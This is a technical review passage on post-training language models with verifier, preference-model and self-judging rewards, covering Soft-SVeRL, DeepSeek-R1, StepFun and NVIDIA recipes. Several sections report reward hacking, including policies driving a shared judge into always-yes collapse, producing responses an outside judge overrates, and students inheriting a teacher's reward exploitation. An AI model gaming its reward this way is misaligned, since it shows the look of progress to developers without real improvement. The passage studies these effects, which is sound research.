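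Self-judging can still work if the model is better at recognising a good solution than at producing one. With Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge in mathematics, its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 38.8%. The judge reasoned at length and the policy in training did not, which may have given the judge an advantage. But training Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own responses barely improved its judging accuracy, and the policy trained with the resulting judge reached only 37.8%. The same training raised Qwen3-32B's judging accuracy by 10 points. The researchers conclude that the judge needs to be substantially more capable than the policy.

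*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested self-judging with graded rewards. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist of requirements for each prompt, and in the basic version the reward is the share of requirements that the judge marks as met. Averaging makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on *K* requirements are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4*K*), which is about 0.03 for eight requirements, compared with up to 0.25 for a single yes/no verdict.

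The benefit of a checklist over a single verdict depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, the checklist gave 84.2% on IFEval and the single verdict gave 80.8%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%.

The researchers then compared outside judges with self-judging. The policy was Command R7B, a model from Cohere:

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval |
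|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-based verifier | 500 | 88.9% |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |

Using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge gave no improvement, and using a judge that changed along with the policy made the policy much worse. If the policy and judge share parameters, an update can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the judge more likely to answer "yes". Dash and colleagues call the second outcome always-yes collapse.

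Their method, Soft-SVeRL, adds three safeguards:

- The model judges each requirement several times, which reduces random errors.
- It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses when its votes mostly agree. With eight votes, six or more "yes" votes make a positive example and three or fewer make a negative one.
- A penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one requirement.

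The penalty can also discourage correct votes, because a response that fails one requirement may meet the others. In one comparison, reducing the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the score from 74.8% to 75.6%. Adding the model's recent responses and increasing the number of votes from three to eight raised the score further, to 77.0%.

The safeguards prevented a collapse over 100 steps, but the run without them lasted 400 steps, so the experiment does not show whether they would work for longer. With the safeguards, self-judging achieved less than a third of the gain from an outside judge, though with less training. Soft-SVeRL still depends on ground truth because the judge needs labelled examples. The researchers designed the method for tasks without exact checks, but they tested it on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check, so the results do not show how it would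 work for an essay.

Other designs also keep something outside the policy's control. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about audio, has the policy compare its own reasoning paths and gives each path a bonus based on how often it wins. It also rewards a correct final answer, and it updates the judge, a copy of the policy, only periodically. SSR-Zero, a machine-translation system described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), keeps less outside the policy's control, since the same model alternates between translating and judging the translations.

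### Whether judging skill carries over

Training a judge on problems with known answers and then using it for every task assumes that learning to recognise correct answers also helps it recognise good responses when a task has no strictly correct answer. The direct test would be to train a judge only on checkable problems, use it to reward a chat policy, and compare the result with a chat policy rewarded by the same judge before that training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* left trained judges for chat to future work, so the evidence is indirect.

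Some evidence supports the assumption. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B judge matched or beat preference models on most of the chat tests. In *Beyond Correctness*, models that reasoned before judging predicted people's choices between creative texts far better than scalar reward models did. But these models had also learned from text and feedback about style, tone and helpfulness, so their success may not come from skill at checkable problems. Other evidence contradicts the assumption. RLBFF's generative reward model was the best at recognising correct answers but did worse than a Bradley-Terry model on qualities such as relevance and repetition.

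Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a similar way of training judges on general instructions, most of which have no correct answer. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores from 0 to 9 as the labels. The smaller Qwen3 judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning, then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

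where *s* is GPT-OSS-120B's score and ŝ is the judge's. A judge that gives 6 when the label is 8 therefore earns about 0.95.

Reinforcement learning mainly taught these judges to format their output properly. They had to learn by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, because training on its scores alone was not enough. RLLM's mathematics judge needed no examples of reasoning to imitate, which suggests that RLLM's training method may not transfer easily to open-ended tasks. However, RLLM's judge was also larger, with 32 billion parameters compared with at most 8 billion here.

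Accuracy on a fixed test again poorly predicted how useful a judge would be in training. After fine-tuning, judges that reasoned agreed with GPT-OSS-120B only slightly more than judges that did not, but the policies trained with them earned much higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B. These policies had learned to produce responses that GPT-OSS-120B overrated, rather than better responses. A judge trained on another model's labels instead of known answers can learn that model's weaknesses along with its standards.

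Experiments on policies show a related asymmetry. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied both the prompts and the reward:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
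| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a preference model improved mathematics nearly as much as RLVR did, except on the hardest problems. Training on mathematics improved chat much less, whichever reward was used. The gap remained even for a model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, which scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. These results concern the policy's skill, not the judge's, but they suggest that learning to reach correct answers does not teach a model everything people value in a conversation.

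The mathematics gains should be interpreted with some caution because Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, and the main comparison did not include a random-reward run. The starting model also matters. Yin and colleagues used the same Skywork preference model that barely improved Qwen3-1.7B on hard-to-verify problems in the RLLM experiments. Their policy had received no post-training, whereas Qwen3-1.7B had already been trained extensively on mathematics. A preference reward may be enough to bring out mathematical ability that a base model already has, but not to improve a model that has already learned to use that ability.

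## Using different rewards for different tasks and training stages

Most developers who publish their recipes sort training prompts by kind and choose a suitable reward for each. For example, a verifier scores answers to a question about the sum of the primes below 20, and a reward model or an LLM judge scores explanations of opportunity cost. Developers can train on both kinds of prompt in one run or in separate stages.

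A hybrid reward such as HERO's scores the same response with both signals, so the developer has to decide how much a good style can make up for a wrong answer. Assigning each prompt to only one signal mostly avoids that decision. The policy might learn accuracy from math prompts and clarity from conversational ones, then apply both where needed, but no reward directly trains it to combine them. For example, a response to a request for a beginner's proof that there are infinitely many primes would be scored by either a proof checker or a preference model, but not both.

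### Mixing prompts in one batch

GRPO makes mixing the two kinds of reward easier because it compares a response only with others to the same prompt. Suppose four rollouts for the prime-number question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a reward model gives four explanations of opportunity cost 12.3, 12.1, 12.1 and 12.1. In both groups, the best response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so the reward model's different scale does not matter. The developer balances the two kinds of training mainly by choosing the share of prompts of each kind.

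That share can change during training. Suppose a batch has 80 mathematics prompts and 20 conversations. If the policy gets all its rollouts right or all of them wrong on 48 of the mathematics prompts, only 32 still produce an update. All 20 conversations still produce one, because a reward model's scores almost never tie. Conversations then make up 38% of the prompts that produce an update instead of 20%, and the preference reward gains influence even though the developer didn't choose this. Replacing each prompt that produces no update with one of the same kind that does would prevent this.

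PPO does not divide rewards by their spread for each prompt, so in a mixed batch a reward model with widely spread scores could outweigh a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. Developers can rescale the rewards or train in separate stages.

Developers also have to decide which prompts count as verifiable. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes how StepFun, a Chinese developer, did this for a 10-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. A language model checked each candidate prompt four times, and StepFun kept only the prompts on which all four checks agreed. It also sampled 24 responses to each prompt and dropped prompts whose responses all passed or all failed. The preference stage used prompts with no definite answer.

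Using a checkable label for an open-ended exchange can leave out something useful. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes instructions for judging whether an assistant's message to a student is accurate. A message that only praises or summarises counts as inaccurate because it sets no checkable target. This makes the label stricter, but a policy trained on it alone would learn to stop encouraging students.

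### DeepSeek-R1's two stages

*DeepSeek-R1* documents an early case in detail. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning. The first stage of reinforcement learning then used only rule-based rewards, including one for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. A second round of fine-tuning then used about 800,000 examples, combining the model's own best solutions with other kinds of writing.

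DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Mathematics, code and logic prompts kept their rule-based rewards. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it found that more steps with a preference reward might lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with only rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. If DeepSeek kept the first stage's batch size of 32 questions, the preference rewards applied to fewer than 12,800 prompts, since each batch also contained reasoning problems.

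The paper writes the reward as a sum:

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{language}}$$

The sum describes the rewards across a whole batch, not a hybrid reward for each response. Responses to mathematics problems receive the first term, while the second applies to general prompts. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the reward model for that set scores the response. DeepSeek adds the language reward for both mathematics and general prompts.

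To build training data for the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times in randomised order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. It also matched the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the model would not learn to favour longer responses. When used to train the language model, the helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to limit its effect on the reasoning. The safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

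DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Latest stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, rules only | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general writing | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, rules and preferences | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

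Training with rule-based rewards alone raised AIME by 15 points, but one of the two chat benchmarks rose while the other fell. The last stage raised the chat benchmarks by 25.5 and 16.7 points and also improved the mathematics and programming scores. The preference reward probably caused most of the chat gain, since rule-based rewards alone had not produced anything similar. The table has no result from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, so it does not isolate their effect.

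The ArenaHard gain also needs some caution because the policy trained on a reward that resembled the test. DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs for the helpfulness model using ArenaHard's prompt format, although a different model, GPT-4, judged the test itself.

### Which reward comes first

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first version, suggests a second reason for DeepSeek's order, which is that reasoning skills are fragile at first and rule-based rewards should establish them before it is safe to add a less reliable reward. DeepSeek itself cites only reward hacking as the reason for its 400-step limit.

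StepFun's reason is closer to the survey's, as it wanted to establish a logical foundation on verifiable tasks before training on subjective preferences. It trained STEP3-VL-10B for 600 iterations of RLVR, each with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, then for 300 iterations of RLHF, each with 512 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. This totals about 4.9 million rollouts with verifiable rewards and 1.2 million with preference rewards. StepFun then used verifiable tasks for a final 500 iterations to teach the model to combine several of its own attempts into one answer.

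StepFun separated the two kinds of prompt, but its preference stage still included some checks on open-ended responses. A generative reward model compared each rollout with a response from a stronger model, and StepFun subtracted penalties for mixing languages and for unjustified certainty. A response with an invented reference or link received zero reward, however well it scored otherwise.

Tülu 3 used the opposite order in 2024, with DPO on preference pairs first and RLVR last. A verifier stays reliable under long optimisation better than a reward model does, which is a reason to train on it last and for as long as it helps. However, a long final stage can weaken the style learned before it. Tülu 3 helps limit this by penalising drift from the reference model, which in this order is the preference-tuned model.

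Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on verifiable and open-ended tasks together. On open-ended prompts, the model compared its own responses against rubrics. The developers kept training it as a judge on results from verifiable tasks, hoping this would also improve its more subjective judgments. Like RLLM, this method assumes that skill at recognising correct answers carries over to questions that have no correct answer.

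In late 2025, NVIDIA switched from training on different tasks in separate stages to training on all of them simultaneously, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The mixture for *Nemotron 3 Super* had 21 environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of scoring responses. They covered mathematics, code, science, safety, chat and tool use, among others. Human preferences shaped the model throughout this mixed training and in the final RLHF stage, because NVIDIA used its generative reward model in both.

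Nemotron 3 Super also had a separate stage for software engineering, because those tasks would have held up quicker ones in a shared batch. An agent repairing a code repository takes far longer to finish than a model answering a mathematics question. A separate stage therefore does not always mean that developers found a conflict between rewards.

### Training specialists and merging them

In two reports from 2026, developers instead train several copies of a model, each with the rewards for its own field, then teach one final model to imitate each copy in that copy's field. The method is called on-policy distillation because the final model writes the responses itself and the copies only assess them.

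In NVIDIA's version, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the student answers a prompt and the specialist for that kind of prompt computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of token *y_t*, given the text *c_t* before it, is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)$$

where π_T is the specialist, or teacher, and π_S is the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. Where the two agree, it is zero.

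Unlike GRPO, distillation gives each token its own advantage, and it needs only one rollout per prompt because it doesn't compare rollouts within a group. A teacher trained with a verifier and a teacher trained on preferences both supply probabilities, so the developer doesn't have to put pass/fail rewards and reward-model scores on the same scale.

The student can also copy a teacher's faults. If a preference-trained teacher has learned to exploit its reward model, it gives high probability to outputs that exploit it, and the distillation stage has no other reward to correct this.

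NVIDIA first trained Nemotron 3.5 Super for 120 steps on a mixture of RLVR and RLHF, sending each response to the verifier or reward model for its environment. It then trained copies of the resulting model as specialist teachers. The reasoning teacher trained mostly on science problems. The alignment teacher trained mainly with RLHF. Its generative reward model compared every response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B and averaged the scores on several criteria.

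NVIDIA split the merging into two stages because some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined while others were still improving. The first stage lasted 30 steps, with 60% of prompts assigned to the agentic and reasoning teachers and 20% to the alignment teacher. Chat quality improved more slowly than reasoning, so the second stage ran for 40 larger steps and assigned 30% of prompts to the alignment teacher. Across both stages, the alignment teacher assessed about 15,400 of 56,300 prompts, or 27%.

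In the second stage, NVIDIA replaced the agentic and reasoning teachers with a frozen copy of the student from the end of the first stage. On those teachers' prompts, this copy gives no signal while the student matches it and pulls the student back if it drifts. NVIDIA also blended each teacher's probabilities with the student's in this stage, using 20% teacher and 80% student. In the example where the student's probability is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.02, the blend is 0.164 and the advantage shrinks from −2.30 to −0.20. With this blend, the advantage can never fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22, so one strong disagreement cannot cause a very large update.

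*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method with more than ten teachers. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the one the student generated. This takes more computation, but DeepSeek considers the single-token estimate too noisy and often unstable.

DeepSeek also stopped using scalar reward models. Rules and tests still score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge alongside its other tasks. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring robust with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. A small Cohere model became much worse when it judged itself without safeguards, so training the judge probably matters a great deal. DeepSeek's model is also far larger, which may help.

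### Published recipes, 2024–2026

| Model | Report | Tasks with a verifier | Reward for open-ended tasks | Order or mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Mathematics, exact instructions | Preference pairs, used directly through DPO | Preferences, then RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Mathematics, code, logic | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Rules alone, then a mixture for the last 400 steps |
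| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Mathematics, code, logic, exact instructions | The model's own comparisons against rubrics | One mixture |
| STEP3-VL-10B | January 2026 | Mathematics, science, puzzles, visual perception | Generative reward model, with penalties | RLVR, then RLHF, then more RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | Mathematics, code, science, tool use and others | Generative reward model | Mixture, then software engineering, then RLHF |
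| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Mathematics, code and other easily checked tasks | The policy as a judge, guided by rubrics | Separate specialists, then distillation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Mathematics, code, science, finance, video and others | Generative reward model | Mixture, then specialists, then distillation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | October 2026 | Text tasks | None after fine-tuning | RLVR only |

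Every 2026 model in the table with a learned reward for open-ended tasks uses a judge that writes out its reasoning, whereas DeepSeek-R1 used models that output a score. Five of the eight rows are NVIDIA or DeepSeek models, so the table is better evidence of how these two companies changed their methods than of what is typical. Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters to Super's 120 billion, shows that a developer can leave out preference rewards and rely on fine-tuning for conversation.

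The checks behind "verifiable" rewards vary, and some use a language model. NVIDIA's reasoning teacher received its mathematics and science rewards from a language model that compared answers, and StepFun used GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier for general visual tasks. StepFun's verifier also penalises correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a string comparison cannot detect.

Developers of the leading closed models publish much less about their rewards. Their system cards report test results and safety measures, but generally not which prompts receive which reward, how long each stage lasts or how the signals are weighted. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o rollback gave more detail about the rewards but omitted their weights. The open reports also have gaps. NVIDIA's description of its joint stage gives the number of rollouts per prompt but not the share of prompts that went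 to the reward model, and that share largely determines the balance between rewards in a mixed run.

### Whether one kind of training undoes the other

All these prompts train the same parameters, so an update that improves mathematics can change how the model writes a letter. If the tasks are trained in successive stages, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model, if there is one, protects what the model learned earlier. Mixing the tasks puts prompts for both skills in each batch, so the model is still rewarded for one skill while it learns the other. NVIDIA gives this as its reason for mixing and reports that training on one environment at a time caused severe regressions on other benchmarks.

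DeepSeek makes a seemingly opposite claim. It replaced the mixed stage of its previous pipeline with distillation, and says this largely avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed reinforcement learning. The two claims could both be true. A specialist model that has lost its ability to chat makes a poor final model, but it can still be a good teacher if the student model learns only mathematics from it. NVIDIA's later recipe uses both methods. Each company gives its claim as a reason for a design choice, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of two runs that differ only in how they combine the rewards.

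Controlled experiments are smaller but more informative. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a verifier and on instruction following without one. Training on both tasks together improved performance on both. The two rewards were compatible in this setting, though a mixture of two tasks is much simpler than a mixture of 21 environments.

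Lanchantin and colleagues also compared methods that learn from a fixed set of responses with methods that keep sampling new ones from the policy. The methods that kept sampling did much better on both kinds of task. Among these, GRPO and DPO performed about equally, even when DPO's responses came from a slightly outdated copy of the policy. This complicates comparisons between training recipes, because a developer who samples new responses throughout may get better results than one who tunes preferences on a fixed dataset, for reasons unrelated to the order of the rewards.

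Experiments with one reward at a time suggest that the starting model matters. When Yin and colleagues trained a base model on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 4.3 to 29.9. A base model has little conversational skill to lose, and almost any training that teaches it to answer questions will help. Pyatkin and colleagues started from a model that could already chat, and training it only on instruction checks lowered its score on the same benchmark from 33.5 to 21.3. Their checks also applied to open-ended requests, where a response could pass while ignoring what the user wanted. This is harder to do on mathematics problems, which may be why DeepSeek-R1's rules-only stage did little harm to its chat scores.

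Preference training has also had mixed effects on other skills. It improved mathematics in Yin and colleagues' base model but reduced general knowledge in one of Bhaskar and colleagues' policies. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics scores held up in its final stage, but that stage still rewarded correct mathematics, so this result doesn't show what preference training alone would have done.

Results from finished models are even harder to interpret. Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.7 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, compared with 34.3 for the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, but only 70.9 on IFBench, compared with 82.9 for Ultra. A preference-trained alignment teacher could have produced this pattern by improving conversation while making the model worse at following exact instructions. But the two models also differ in size, training data and many other respects, and NVIDIA used the same chat benchmark to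 evaluate the alignment teacher during development. To isolate the teacher's effect, NVIDIA could repeat the distillation without it and compare the two students on both benchmarks.
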